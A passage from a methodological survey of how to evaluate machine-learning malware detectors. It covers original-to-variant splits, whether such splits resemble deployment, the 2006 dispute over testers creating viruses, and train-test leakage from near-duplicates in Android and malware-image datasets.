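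An original-to-variant split applies the same idea to learned detectors. The malicious training files are all originals, and the malicious test files are all variants of those originals. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the malicious files on each side, $O$ is the set of originals, $V$ the set of variants and $o(v)$ the original from which variant $v$ descends, then

$$M_{\text{train}} \subseteq O, \qquad M_{\text{test}} \subseteq V, \qquad o(v) \in M_{\text{train}} \ \text{ for every } v \in M_{\text{test}}$$

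In the 60-file example, the 12 originals go into the training set and the 48 variants into the test set. The table compares this division with the other divisions of the same files.

| Split | Training files | Test files | Test variants with their original in training | Test variants with a sibling in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 80/20 | 48 | 12 | 81% | 99.5% |
| Time-ordered, after two of the four variants | 36 | 24 | 100% | 100% |
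| Family-disjoint, ten families and two | 50 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Original-to-variant | 12 | 48 | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the only one where the detector is trained on the original but none of its variants. This matters because sibling variants often share features that don't come from the original. If one obfuscation tool made all four variants, it may have left the same traces in each, and a detector trained on one of them could learn those traces. A detector trained without siblings has to rely on features that the transformation left intact or that the variant shares with other malware.

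The rows also differ in the amount of training data. A detector trained on 48 malicious files may beat one trained on 12 simply because it had more examples. Researchers comparing the two splits should therefore also run a random split with only 12 training files. In that split, a test variant still has a sibling in training about half the time, so the comparison remains informative.

Kan and colleagues doubt that tests on known families are worth much. They argue that a detector trained on one member of a family will probably recognise similar members, so a good score on such files can mislead. This objection is serious when the variants are close to copies, but weaker when a transformation changes most of the detector's input. Larson and Leach's AndroDex classifier lost 13.6 points of accuracy on the obfuscated copies, so training on the originals clearly did not make every variant easy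 to detect.

Larson and Shah's library includes a similar-looking split, in which every test item's nearest neighbour is in the training set. They treat the resulting scores as optimistic upper bounds. Their split relates test items to training items by their features, whereas training on originals and testing on variants relates them by descent. After a heavy transformation, a variant's features may be closer to those of an unrelated program than to those of its original.

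A test can be both time-ordered and original-to-variant if all the originals are older than all the variants. An original-to-variant test can't also be family-disjoint, because a variant normally belongs to the same family as its original. Researchers who want to measure detection of both variants and new families therefore need two test sets and should report a score for each.

### Building an original-to-variant split

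The definition above covers only the malicious files. A usable test also needs benign files, an alarm threshold and a baseline. Researchers can build such a test in seven steps.

1. Group the files by origin. If the researchers made the variants themselves, they only need to record which file each one came from. They should still compare the originals with one another, because two of them may be versions of the same program. If originals A and B are such a pair, every variant of A has a relative of much the same kind as a sibling, namely B, in training. Larson and Leach group near-duplicates by linking every pair of sufficiently similar files and then merging chains of links, so that A and C belong together if both resemble B.

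2. Put one original from each group in training. For malware collected from real attacks, the member with the earliest date has to stand in for the original. Given the trouble with dates that Chow and colleagues describe, some of these stand-ins will really be later versions.

3. Keep all the variants out of training, and out of every other decision that shapes the detector, such as which features to use or when to stop training. Kan and colleagues apply the same rule to any test set: whoever tunes the detector must act as if the test labels were unknown. The researchers should also remove variants that look the same to the detector as a training file. Larson and Leach made sure that none of the obfuscated images in their test exactly matched a training image.

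4. Add benign files, with different programs in training and testing. If the same benign program is on both sides, the detector may simply remember it, and the false positive rate will look too low. The benign files should also come from the same sources and the same period as the malware. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell the sources apart, as Drebin did when Chow and colleagues took malware and benign apps from different markets.

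5. Transform some of the benign test files with the same tools, as Aurangzeb and colleagues did for AndroDex. If a detector flags 70% of the variants but also 60% of the obfuscated benign files, it is mostly reacting to obfuscation. These transformed files belong in the test set only. If researchers added them to training while all the malware there was untransformed, the detector could learn that obfuscated files are harmless.

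6. Fix the alarm threshold before scoring any variants. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate requires no malware at all, only some benign files that are in neither training nor testing. Researchers who try several thresholds on the variants and keep the best one will overstate recall. They should report the false positive rate separately for ordinary and transformed benign files, since a threshold that gives 1% on ordinary files may give far more on obfuscated ones.

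7. Score the untouched originals as well as the variants. Christodorescu and Jha did this when they checked that every scanner recognised all eight viruses. Without this baseline, a tester cannot tell whether a transformation hid the malware or the detector had never learned to recognise it.

A study should report results for malicious and benign files separately. Larson and Leach report a single accuracy figure for both kinds of app in AndroDex, so the 13.6-point drop they found could come from missed malware, false alarms or both.

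In the 60-file example, suppose the detector flags 11 of the 12 originals and 33 of the 48 variants, so its recall on variants is 69%. Four of the 15 missed variants descend from the one original it also missed, so the transformation may not be why it missed those four. Among variants of the 11 originals it flags, recall is 33 out of 44, or 75%. Both figures are worth reporting, because the 69% covers all the variants and the 75% shows how often the detector flags a variant when it also flags the original.

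The detector trained on the originals in this baseline, so it may have memorized them and flag nearly all of them. It would probably do somewhat worse on any new file, transformed or not. To measure that drop, researchers can leave some groups out of training and score their originals too. If the detector catches 98% of the originals it trained on, 90% of the held-out originals and 70% of the variants, about 8 points of the 28-point gap between the trained-on originals and the variants may be due to the files being new rather than transformed.

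*Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes a related test in which detectors cannot rely on memory of the test apps. The researchers trained Android detectors on unmodified apps, then tested them on different apps before and after obfuscation. They kept only the 1,303 apps that every obfuscation method could process, so every method was tested on the same apps. Comparing results for the two versions of each app isolates the effect of obfuscation on the detection of malware that is new to the detector. The comparison does not measure how much a detector gains from training on the original, which matters to a vendor whose customers encounter an altered version of a program already in its collection.

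## Does the split resemble deployment?

The case for testing on variants depends on what happens after a vendor releases a detector. Attackers notice that it catches their malware, alter the malware and try again. Researchers who train on originals and test on variants want to imitate this sequence. Their argument has four premises:

1. The detector has learned the known malware before attackers react.
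2. Much new malware is reworked old malware.
3. Attackers keep the changes that deployed detectors miss.
4. The variants in the test resemble the ones attackers make.

If all four conditions hold, recall on variants should predict detection of adapted malware better than recall from a random split does, because in a random split nearly every test variant has another variant of the same original in the training set.

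### Vendors learn known malware and keep learning

Antivirus vendors have long worked in the order that the argument assumes. A vendor obtains a malicious program, adds detection for it and updates its customers' products, which gives attackers a reason to change the program. In a keynote talk, *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, Cavallaro (2023) said that new detection systems trigger an immediate response, which shifts the data and often breaks the assumption that past and future files come from the same distribution. He presented this as a general feature of security and gave no measurement of how fast the response comes.

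But vendors respond too. In an open letter, *AV Testing SANS virus creation*, the independent antivirus researcher Harley (2006) wrote that most vendors already updated their products at least daily and usually had detection ready within hours of a new virus being reported. A frozen detector's recall measures detection at the moment a variant first appears, so it overstates the harm if the vendor catches up before most of the attacks take place.

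Suppose a frozen detector has recall $R$ on variants, every variant accounts for the same number of attacks, and the vendor's next update catches all the variants that the detector missed. If a share $s$ of each missed variant's attacks come after the update, then

$$\text{share of attacks stopped} = R + (1-R)s$$

If a detector has a recall of 60% before an update and 100% after it, it stops 80% of attacks when half of them come after the update, but only 64% when a tenth do. Attackers who replace their files every few hours leave the vendor little time to update the detector, so the frozen score is close to the share of those attacks it would stop in deployment.

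Once a few variants are in circulation, the vendor can collect them and train on them, so the detector has learned from earlier variants as well as the original by the time the next one appears. An original-to-variant split therefore resembles deployment more closely for the first variants after attackers change their methods than for later ones.

Freezing a commercial product has become difficult because many products consult the vendor's servers during a scan. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, collected arguments about test design in *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016, first adopted in 2009). One is that testers either cannot freeze such products or cannot prove what the products would have detected on the day a threat appeared. The testing lab AV-Comparatives last ran its separate tests of heuristic and behavioural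 detection in 2014. Its *Archive of AV-C Tests/Reviews 2004-2024* lists them as discontinued, either because they are of lower interest today or because other tests partly cover the same abilities. Researchers can still freeze a detector they trained themselves, but its score describes one component of a product on one day.

### New files and new programs

In Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*, Evon Beckford, a senior director at the US consumer group Consumers Union, gave the usual reason for expecting variants, which is that virus writers, particularly inexperienced ones, modify existing viruses. He said most viruses are made this way, but gave no figure.

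AMTSO put the number of new, unique malware samples at more than 45,000 a day in 2009, and the AV-TEST and Kaspersky counts for 2022 were roughly nine times as high. Attackers can hardly have written that many unrelated programs, so a large part of the total must be altered copies of older ones. But the counts don't give the share of variants, because a repacked old program and a newly written one each add one unique file.

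*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides a small example. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware files with some connection to AI for the report, ranging from ransomware that calls a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Only 12 of them (3%) appeared on customers' computers protected by the company's software. Most of the rest were research demonstrations, files that organisations used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding.

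Of those 12 files, seven were builds of FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. (The list of file hashes in the same article has eight.) The builds share a code base and were compiled within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a language model, since producing another variant may take little more than another prompt. That would make variants easier to produce and more common. But these seven did not evade the company's products, which classified all of them as malware and raised an alert for each one that ran.

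The 3% figure probably underestimates how much of this malware reaches users. Unit 42 searched its records for 405 specific hashes, so a repacked copy of a listed program would not have matched. Malware that nobody had recognised could not have been on the list, which also makes the perfect detection record less impressive. The endpoint data end in June 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

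The main objection to relying on variants is that detectors also face wholly new families, which an original-to-variant test doesn't include. AI could make new families either more or less common relative to variants. If a language model makes writing a program from scratch as easy as reworking an old one, attackers have less reason to start from code that vendors already know.

The boundary between new families and variants also changes over time and differs between vendors. The first FunkSec build a vendor receives belongs to a new family, and the next day's build is a variant. For a competitor that missed the first build, the second still belongs to a new family.

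### Attackers who check their malware first

Observers of the antivirus industry have long held that malware authors test their work against popular products. Schneier (2006), in *Why the Top-Selling Antivirus Programs Aren't the Best*, wrote that the real reason the best-selling products performed badly was that malware authors made sure their programs could get past those products before release. Harley wrote in the same year that malware authors worked hard at altering their programs until the main products no longer detected them.

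Better evidence came on 27 May 2025, when US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, a website where malware developers could test whether antivirus programs would detect their files. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest services of its kind in the world. According to heise's *Operation Endgame*, AVCheck's customers paid for discretion. Malware authors had a reason to avoid VirusTotal, which keeps every uploaded file and can pass it on to antivirus vendors.

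*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes the seizure of four domains and a server. Some of the sites sold "crypting", which makes malware harder for antivirus programs to detect, so a customer could have a file altered and then check the result. Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the services were for, and court documents allege links to known ransomware groups. The Netherlands Police say that suspects in Operation Endgame, a wider international campaign against malware services, commonly used services like AVCheck. In January 2026, Dutch officers arrested a suspect at Schiphol airport. Red Hot Cyber links the suspect to two companies that allegedly gave customers access to AVCheck.

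The official accounts show that criminals paid to have files checked before release. They don't include how many files were checked or how often a bad result led a customer to change a file, so the share of malware selected this way is unknown.

Even a modest share would matter a great deal for a test score. Suppose a detector flags 70% of variants made without reference to any detector. An attacker who checks each variant and discards those that the detector flags will need 1/0.3, or about three, attempts on average to find one that it misses. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one in ten attempts is

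$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The detector's recall on the variants this attacker releases is zero, although its test score was 70%. If a quarter of all released variants come from attackers who check this way, overall recall is 0.75 × 70%, or 52.5%. If half do, overall recall is 35%.

This calculation applies only to detectors the attacker can check files against. A detector that exists only in a research paper would lose less, and how much less depends on how many of its misses it shares with the products the attacker checked. A product may also recover some of the loss when the file runs, if the attacker checked only its scan of the file on disk.

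Checking before release is also a problem for the first premise. If attackers tune a program before anyone outside their group has seen it, the vendor never receives an untuned original. The first file it collects is one its product has already missed, and splitting the vendor's collection into originals and variants cannot reproduce that order of events.

However, many changes to malware are automatic and not aimed at a particular detector. AMTSO describes a common technique called server-side polymorphism, in which a server periodically hands out a different version of the same program, often simply by repacking it. This is meant to defeat signatures in general, and the attacker need not check each copy. A laboratory test on unselected variants models such malware fairly well, but it is a poor guide to malware from AVCheck's customers, where it probably gives detectors too high a score.

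### Laboratory changes and real ones

Small changes made in a lab can cause commercial products to miss known malware. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) tested consumer products from 14 vendors, listed by name in AMTSO's *AV-Comparatives* (2026), on known tools from advanced persistent threats, which are long-running campaigns against chosen targets. When the original files were allowed to run, every product detected more than 99% of them. AV-Comparatives then made minor changes that altered the files' hashes but not their behaviour, and detection rates fell for some products.

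Many of those altered files would count as copies rather than variants under the definition used here. Some products evidently still depended on details an attacker can change with almost no effort. This doesn't show that heavier laboratory transformations match what attackers do.

Cavallaro sets out four conditions for a realistic altered program. An attacker must be able to make the changes, the malicious function must survive, the result must look plausible, and the changes must withstand any processing the detector applies before it analyses the file. These are useful checks on a test set, but many datasets are built without checking the second. A variant that meets all four is one an attacker could make, but only files from real attacks can show whether attackers do make such variants, and how often.

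There are reasons to expect test variants to differ from real ones. According to one argument in AMTSO's paper, much malware uses custom packers that testers cannot obtain, so a test with publicly available packers omits an important part of the real variation. Real variants also tend to combine changes, some of which no obfuscation tool can make. The mismatch can raise or lower scores, because a laboratory transformation may be milder than real ones or may disguise a program far more heavily than most attackers do.

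### The quarrel over made-to-order variants

In August 2006, a public dispute arose over whether testers should make variants at all. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reported that Consumer Reports, the magazine of Consumers Union, had announced that it created 5,500 "new virus variants derived from six categories of ..." and used them to compare 12 products. A consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, made the files. The magazine wanted to test heuristics, the rules that let a product flag suspicious code or behaviour for which it has no signature. Consumers Union considered it pointless to test products on viruses the products already detected.

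Almost the whole industry objected to the magazine's test. Symantec, which declined to comment, was the only exception Datamation found among the vendors. Some objections were about safety, since new viruses might escape from the laboratory, and others were about principle. *Respecting the testing* (Hawes, 2006), published in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, compared the magazine's conduct to criminal activity and complained of the extra work for analysts who would eventually have to process the files.

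Consumer Reports had called its variants "the kind you'd most likely encounter in real life". *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, by Eckelberry, reproduces a response from Igor Muttik of the antivirus company McAfee, who said the testers could not know this. The magazine also had not published how it made or checked the variants. Harley pointed out that virus generators often produce files that don't work, so all 5,500 files in the collection might be useless. The products with the highest scores would then be the ones that raised the most false alarms.

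The critics preferred retrospective testing, which tests an out-of-date scanner on malware that appeared after its last update. Abrams (2006), writing for the antivirus company ESET, argued in *How do you test anti virus for unknown virus detection* that this method uses only threats people really encounter and doesn't require anyone to create new ones.

The protest involved commercial interests, since the vendors were defending their own products and independent testing organisations were already selling the kind of test that the critics recommended. Hawes himself wrote that such organisations depend on the antivirus community and follow its beliefs. Peter Firstbrook, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the vendors' reaction ridiculous and said that catching known viruses was no great achievement. Larry Seltzer, a columnist at eWeek, noted in *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006)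 that many people in his position had considered making test viruses but hadn't done it. In eWeek's *The Malware Testing Standards Problem*, he defended the idea of using laboratory variants to test heuristics. He had not read the test that drew the protest and did not defend it, but he thought it would have been much more interesting if it had included real viruses alongside the made ones.

Harley's objection about broken files is the strongest of these, but a tester can answer it by checking that the variants work and publishing the method. Muttik's is harder to answer because even careful laboratory work can't show which changes attackers will choose.

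AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), first adopted in October 2008, the year AMTSO was founded, forbids creating new malware for tests. It adds that there are legitimate reasons to change existing malware for testing and that the rule is not meant to prevent this. Under that reading, researchers may obfuscate known malicious apps.

The line between the two is less clear than it sounds, so the paper that AMTSO adopted a year later is set out as a debate. It attributes none of the arguments to AMTSO itself. One side argues that repacking a program does not make it new, because malware is a set of functions rather than a particular sequence of bytes. The other side replies that some packers add functions of their own, such as resistance to analysis, and that repacking a virus that spreads by copying its own file does create a new variant.

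The same paper contains an argument against imitating attackers that also applies to original-to-variant tests. Testers can wait for attackers to make a change and then use the attackers' files, and a test based on a change attackers never make doesn't imitate any real attack. The reply is that waiting takes time, which seems right because a vendor wants to know about a weakness before it affects customers. But this supports using laboratory variants as an early warning, not to estimate how many real attacks a product will stop.

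The paper also covers tests like Christodorescu and Jha's, in which a tester repacks malware that a product already detects and scans it again. This shows clearly whether the product still detects the malware after one particular packer is used. AMTSO's debaters were much less impressed by testers who use ten packers to turn 1,000 samples into 10,000, which still represent only 1,000 programs.

AMTSO's later guidance favours real files. *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018) describes the ideal source as one that provides real, prevalent, fresh and diverse samples, collected independently of the vendors. AMTSO now lists the debate paper in the archive on its *Documents* page, separately from its recent and core guidance.

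### Repeats, variants and new families

A deployed detector meets several kinds of malware at once. Some files are exact repeats of known malware, some are variants of it, and some belong to new families. Let $w_r$, $w_v$ and $w_n$ be the shares of these three groups among the malicious files that users encounter, and $R_r$, $R_v$ and $R_n$ the detector's recall on each. The deployed detection rate is then a weighted average:

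$$D = w_rR_r + w_vR_v + w_nR_n, \qquad w_r+w_v+w_n=1$$

An original-to-variant test estimates only $R_v$, and a family-disjoint test estimates $R_n$. Neither test provides the weights, and without them the deployed rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest of the three recalls.

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both catch all repeats. A catches 70% of variants and 40% of new families, while B catches 60% of each. The table shows how their detection rates in deployment depend on the mix of malware.

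| Repeats | Variants | New families | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 73% | 68% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 64% | 68% |

Detector A's recall on variants is 70% in every row, but its deployed rate ranges from 64% to 82%. The ranking also changes, because A is 10 points better on variants but 20 points worse on new families. It has the higher deployed rate only when variants are more than twice as common as new families. A vendor that used an original-to-variant test to choose between the two would always choose A.

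The weights also depend on whether researchers count files or encounters. In Unit 42's data, FunkSec accounts for most of the 12 files, but the file customers encountered most often was a fake recipe application, which appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off more than 9,600 alerts. It is only one of the 12 files, but it outweighs everything else when researchers count encounters, and most of those encounters were repeats of an identical file.

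A time-ordered test comes closest to the detection rate in deployment because its test files include both variants and new families. However, researchers usually keep only one copy of each hash, so a file that reached one user counts as much as one that reached a million. The measured rate can therefore be too low for a product whose customers mostly encounter old malware, and Harley noted that many malicious programs keep circulating for months or years after their discovery.

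AMTSO's principles encourage testers to publish several measurements of a product's effectiveness, because a single one can mislead. Their example is the balance between missed malware and false alarms, but the same reasoning applies to the three recalls. A reader who has all three can weight them to fit a particular organisation.

### Better than random, better than time-ordered

A direct test of the argument would take years. Researchers would score several detectors on a random split and on an original-to-variant split, using only files available by a chosen date. They would then deploy the detectors, collect the variants that attackers released afterwards, and check which split's scores were closer to the detectors' recall on those variants. Police statements and vendors' records support parts of the argument but can't replace this comparison.

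A test on variants plausibly predicts a detector's performance in deployment better than a random split does. When attackers first change their methods, a vendor has no variants made with the new methods to train on. A random split puts some of these variants in the training set, so its score is likely to be too high for the first variants. Training only on originals corrects this error. If attackers also select variants that the detector misses, both scores are too high, and the random split's score is usually further off.

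The claim fails if the laboratory changes are much harsher than those attackers make. Suppose a detector scores 97% on a random split and later catches 90% of the variants that attackers release. The random split overestimated detection by 7 points, so the original-to-variant score would have to be above 83% to come closer. Testing on heavy obfuscation that few attackers use could easily push the score below that. The claim therefore depends most on how closely the test variants resemble real ones.

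A time-ordered split is a stronger alternative. It uses changes that attackers actually made, including those that passed the attackers' own checks. Its training data also includes whatever sibling variants had appeared by the end of the training period, much as a vendor's would. It is the better choice for forecasting the overall detection rate over the coming months, and Kan and colleagues designed TESSERACT for that purpose.

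Researchers can also estimate recall on variants from a time-ordered test, by reporting recall on later members of known families separately from recall on new families. If the dates and family labels are right, this estimate is probably a better guide to real variants than results on laboratory files. But it doesn't show why the detector missed a file, because the originals are unknown. An original-to-variant test on laboratory files can show this, and researchers can run it before any attacker has made the same change.

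The malware in a time-ordered dataset comes from attackers who were adapting to the products on the market at the time, so a detector that nobody has deployed yet benefits from never having been a target. Laboratory variants made without reference to the detector give it the same advantage. In both cases, the test measures recall before attackers have had a chance to study the detector.

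## Leakage between originals and variants

In most machine learning tests, a close relation between training and test files is a flaw. An evaluation that trains a detector on original malware and tests it on their variants depends on that relation, so researchers have to decide which shared information belongs in the test rather than remove all of it.

The original and its malicious label belong in the training set, because the test simulates a vendor that has already caught the original. Leakage is the use of any information that the developer could not have had on the day the first variant appeared, such as another variant of the same original, a label that antivirus engines agreed on only later, or an alarm threshold chosen by looking at the variants' scores. What counts as leakage depends on the moment the test simulates. Training on another variant of the same original is leakage if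 the test simulates an attacker's first change, but it may not be if the test simulates the fifth change.

### Variants that look unchanged to the detector

A detector scores a file from its features, and two files with different hashes can have identical features. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* that this happens often with Android apps. If the features record only which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls, a variant that changes neither has the same features as its original, so the detector gives both the same score.

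A variant with the same features as its original is not quite leakage by the definition above, since the vendor has the original. But flagging it shows only that the detector remembers its training data. Liu and colleagues do count such files as leakage, because including them makes it hard to separate memorisation from generalisation. In a test on variants, it seems best to leave them out of the main score and report how many there were. Suppose 300 of 1,000 variants have the same features as their originals, and the detector flags all 300 as well as 420 of the other 700. Recall is 72% overall, but 60% on the variants whose features differ from their originals'.

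Comparing file hashes will not find these files. Researchers have to convert every file into features first and compare the results.

### Ten image datasets

Larson and Leach audited ten datasets that present malware as images and showed how much file hashes can miss. Most represent each byte of a program as a shade of grey and wrap the bytes into rows. An image classifier then learns to tell malware families apart or, in some datasets, to separate malware from benign programs.

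Apps with repeated file hashes had already been removed from MalNet-Tiny, an Android dataset, and the audit confirmed that none were left. Yet 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Each image shows only an app's bytecode, and re-signing an app changes its file hash but not its bytecode. In MaleX, a dataset of about a million Windows programs, 17,317 images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and benign programs, so no classifier could label all of them correctly from the image alone.

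Larson and Leach also looked for near-duplicates, meaning images that differ slightly. In MaleVis, a dataset of Windows malware, 5.1% of the images in the published test set had an exact copy in the training set, but 50.6% had an exact copy or a near-duplicate. This overlap affects any score reported on the published split.

They then retrained classifiers on the seven datasets small enough for repeated training. They compared ordinary random splits with splits that kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The leakage column is for the published split if there is one, and otherwise for a random split.

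| Dataset | Test images with a copy or near-duplicate in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 (not significant) |
| AndroDex originals | 44.3% | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 |
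| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 |

Malimg is an exception. A third of its test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, but removing the duplicates hardly changes the score. Leakage can inflate a score only if the detector would otherwise have made mistakes, and Malimg's families are so easy to tell apart that decision trees reach 98.4% on thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels.

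Removing duplicates also leaves less to train on, and MaleVis lost 58% of its images. To test whether smaller training sets caused the drop in accuracy, Larson and Leach kept each cleaned test set fixed and removed any image resembling a test image from the remaining files. They then trained ResNet-50 on sets with and without extra copies. The copies did not help at any training set size. Even using the full remaining pool, which had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images as the cleaned training set, changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. So the drop came from losing test images that had a copy in training.

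A simpler check, which needs no retraining, is to score the leaked and clean test images separately. Larson and Leach did this with classifiers trained on the ordinary random splits. The classifiers got at least 94.1% of the leaked images right on every dataset. After adjustment for the mix of families, accuracy was lower on the clean images than on the leaked ones, by about 21 points on MalNet-Tiny and 33 points on MOTIF. Researchers who test on variants can run the same check for any suspected leakage if they record which test files it affects.

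Most of these results are for naming a malware family or type, which is a different task from detection. AndroDex is the only one of the seven where the classifier had to separate malware from benign programs. Its drop was significant for ResNet-50 but not for the other two image classifiers Larson and Leach tried.

### Duplicates in feature-based detectors

Leakage may be unusually severe when programs are represented as images. Larson and Leach compared images with feature lists using MOTIF, which supplies both the program files and a standard list of static features for each. Only 2.2% of the feature lists were near-duplicates, and removing them did not lower accuracy. When they converted the same programs to images, 19.7% were near-duplicates, and removing these lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Different programs often share headers, padding and code added by packers, which can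 make their images almost identical.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) removed duplicates from several Android datasets, and later papers disagree about what they found. Larson and Leach report that the accuracy of supervised classification, which learns from labelled files, stayed largely the same. Tegegn and Rubin cite the same work among studies showing that duplication significantly affects trained models. Larson and Leach's account is more specific about the kind of model, and it matches their own findings with MOTIF's features.

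Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, found that removing duplicates worsened some detectors' results and improved others'. They treated two apps as duplicates if both called the same system functions the same number of times. This rule cut the malware almost by half, from 4,800 apps to 2,588, but removed only about a tenth of the benign apps. When they trained and tested on the filtered data, Drebin's recall fell from 95.3% to 92.5% and its false positive rate rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. Another detector, BasicBlocks, improved on both measures, with recall rising from 82.3% to 88.0%. A large group of duplicates in the test data can raise or lower a detector's score, depending on whether it classifies the group correctly. Duplicates in the training data can also make a detector less sensitive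 to rarer kinds of malware.

Liu and colleagues found much larger effects when they looked separately at test apps whose features matched those of a training app. They first examined a detector by Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) that retrains every month on a small number of newly labelled apps. All the test apps were newer than the training apps, but roughly 10% to 40% of them in one dataset, and 10% to 30% in another, had the same features as a training app. With 50 new labels a month, removing these apps from the test lowered balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign apps correctly passed) from 92.6% to 90.2% on the first dataset and from 84.8% to 71.9% on the second. The detector still had a higher F1 than the older detectors it was compared with, but its lead on the second dataset shrank from 15.9 points to 2.6.

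In Liu and colleagues' second case, removing the matching apps reversed the ranking of two detectors. They compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with a neural network that reads a map of the paths through an app's code, and tested both on eight successive periods. On all the test apps, the random forest had the higher F1 and balanced accuracy in every period. After they removed the test apps that either detector represents identically or almost identically to a training app, the neural network did better in seven of the eight periods. In the first period, the random forest's recall fell from 84% to 27%, while the network's fell from 83% to 60%. The published miss rates imply that only 92 of 480 malicious apps remained in that test, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

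Liu and colleagues argue that a learned detector is mainly useful for apps other than known malware, which signatures and other methods that need fewer resources already catch. The full test set is still arguably the realistic one, because a deployed detector has to judge every app, including familiar ones. To test their argument, they built a combined detector that looked for a matching training app first and used the learned detector only if it found none. The version with a neural network did better on the full test set than a random forest, whether or not the random forest used the same lookup. This supports reporting separate scores for test apps with and without a match in the training set, and the argument applies equally to variants.

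### Setting a near-duplicate threshold

Finding near-duplicates, unlike exact matches, requires choosing a measure of similarity and a cut-off. Larson and Leach used a perceptual hash, a 64-bit string that is similar for images that look similar. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their hashes differed in at most four bits.

The measured leakage depends on the cut-off for matching hashes. For MaleVis, the leaked share of the test set was 38.3% when hashes had to be identical and 50.6% with a cut-off of four bits. The drop in accuracy was 3.67 points at zero bits, 5.87 at two, 6.12 at four and 7.34 at eight. There was leakage at every setting, but any figure for its size needs to include the cut-off.

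To check whether a four-bit threshold was too loose, Larson and Leach counted pairs of near-duplicates with different family labels. These were at most 0.15% of the pairs on five of the seven datasets, so the filter rarely merged different families. It could still have merged an original with a genuine variant, because both have the same family label. For MOTIF, they also compared the program files behind the images using TLSH, a fuzzy hash designed to give similar results for similar files. The median distance was 4 for pairs whose image hashes differed by one to four bits, against 280 for other pairs from the same family, so most of the pairs that the filter caught were close copies.

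Filtering copies of the training samples out of the test set takes more care when the test uses variants, because a variant is supposed to resemble its original. A filter that is too loose leaves copies in the test, which raises the score. One that is too strict also removes mildly altered variants, which attackers may well use, and leaves only the heavily altered ones.

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 variants and catches 99% of the 300 near-copies, 80% of the 400 mildly altered variants and 40% of the 300 heavily altered ones.

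| Variants kept in the test | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 73.7% |
| Mildly and heavily altered | 700 | 62.9% |
| Heavily altered only | 300 | 40.0% |

All three scores come from the same detector. Researchers can make this choice visible by excluding only exact matches from the main score and reporting recall separately for several ranges of similarity to the original.

Filtering Windows malware by fuzzy hash can miss many samples from the same family. In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 samples using two fuzzy hashes, SSDeep and TLSH, at commonly used cut-offs. The groups were fairly pure, with precision of about 96%, but recall was only about 17% because most families were split across many groups.

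The same filter can delete unrelated files. Nine of the ten largest SSDeep groups contained more than one supposed family. One held 173 samples from 19 families, probably because their authors all used the same tool to turn scripts into programs. A single cut-off can therefore be too low for some files and too high for others.

Keeping one app per package name has a similar cost. Tegegn and Rubin acknowledge that it can wrongly remove repackaged malware.

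### Siblings and mistaken origins

Near-duplicate filters often miss variants of the same original because the variants can differ greatly overall and still share traces of the tool that made them. Larson and Leach recount that Nataraj and colleagues, who introduced malware images in 2011, noticed that members of a family still resembled one another after going through the same packer.

Researchers who record each variant's origin can keep siblings out of training and can also measure how much a sibling would have helped. In the earlier example of 12 originals with four variants each, they could train one detector on the originals plus one variant of each, and another on the originals plus 12 unrelated malicious files. Both detectors would train on 24 malicious files and be tested on the same 36 remaining variants. The difference in recall would show how much the siblings contributed.

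Malware from real attacks comes without a record of which file it was derived from. To check for leakage, researchers can find the training file that most resembles each test file. If that file is closer to the test file than the supposed original is, it may be another variant of the same malware. Researchers can remove such files from training, retrain the detector and see whether its score falls.

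Wrong family labels make this harder, because they can place a related sample in another family or an unrelated program among the variants. In Malimg, Larson and Leach found a group of near-duplicate images in which 800 files were labelled as one family and 106 as another.

Vitale and colleagues found some of these errors by comparing the family labels of files with the same authentihash, a hash of a Windows program that leaves out its digital signature and, in their version, any data appended to the end. Only seven groups of files with the same authentihash had conflicting labels. None of those files had appended data, so the files in each group had the same code and the conflicts had to be labelling errors. Four of the conflicts came from two names for one family, and the rest from three mislabelled samples.

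The check has few false alarms but finds only a small part of the leakage, since more than 99% of the groups contained a single file. Self-extracting archives also require care, because the malware may be in the appended data. For important test files, published analyses of the malware are better evidence of origin than another automatic label.

### Information from the future

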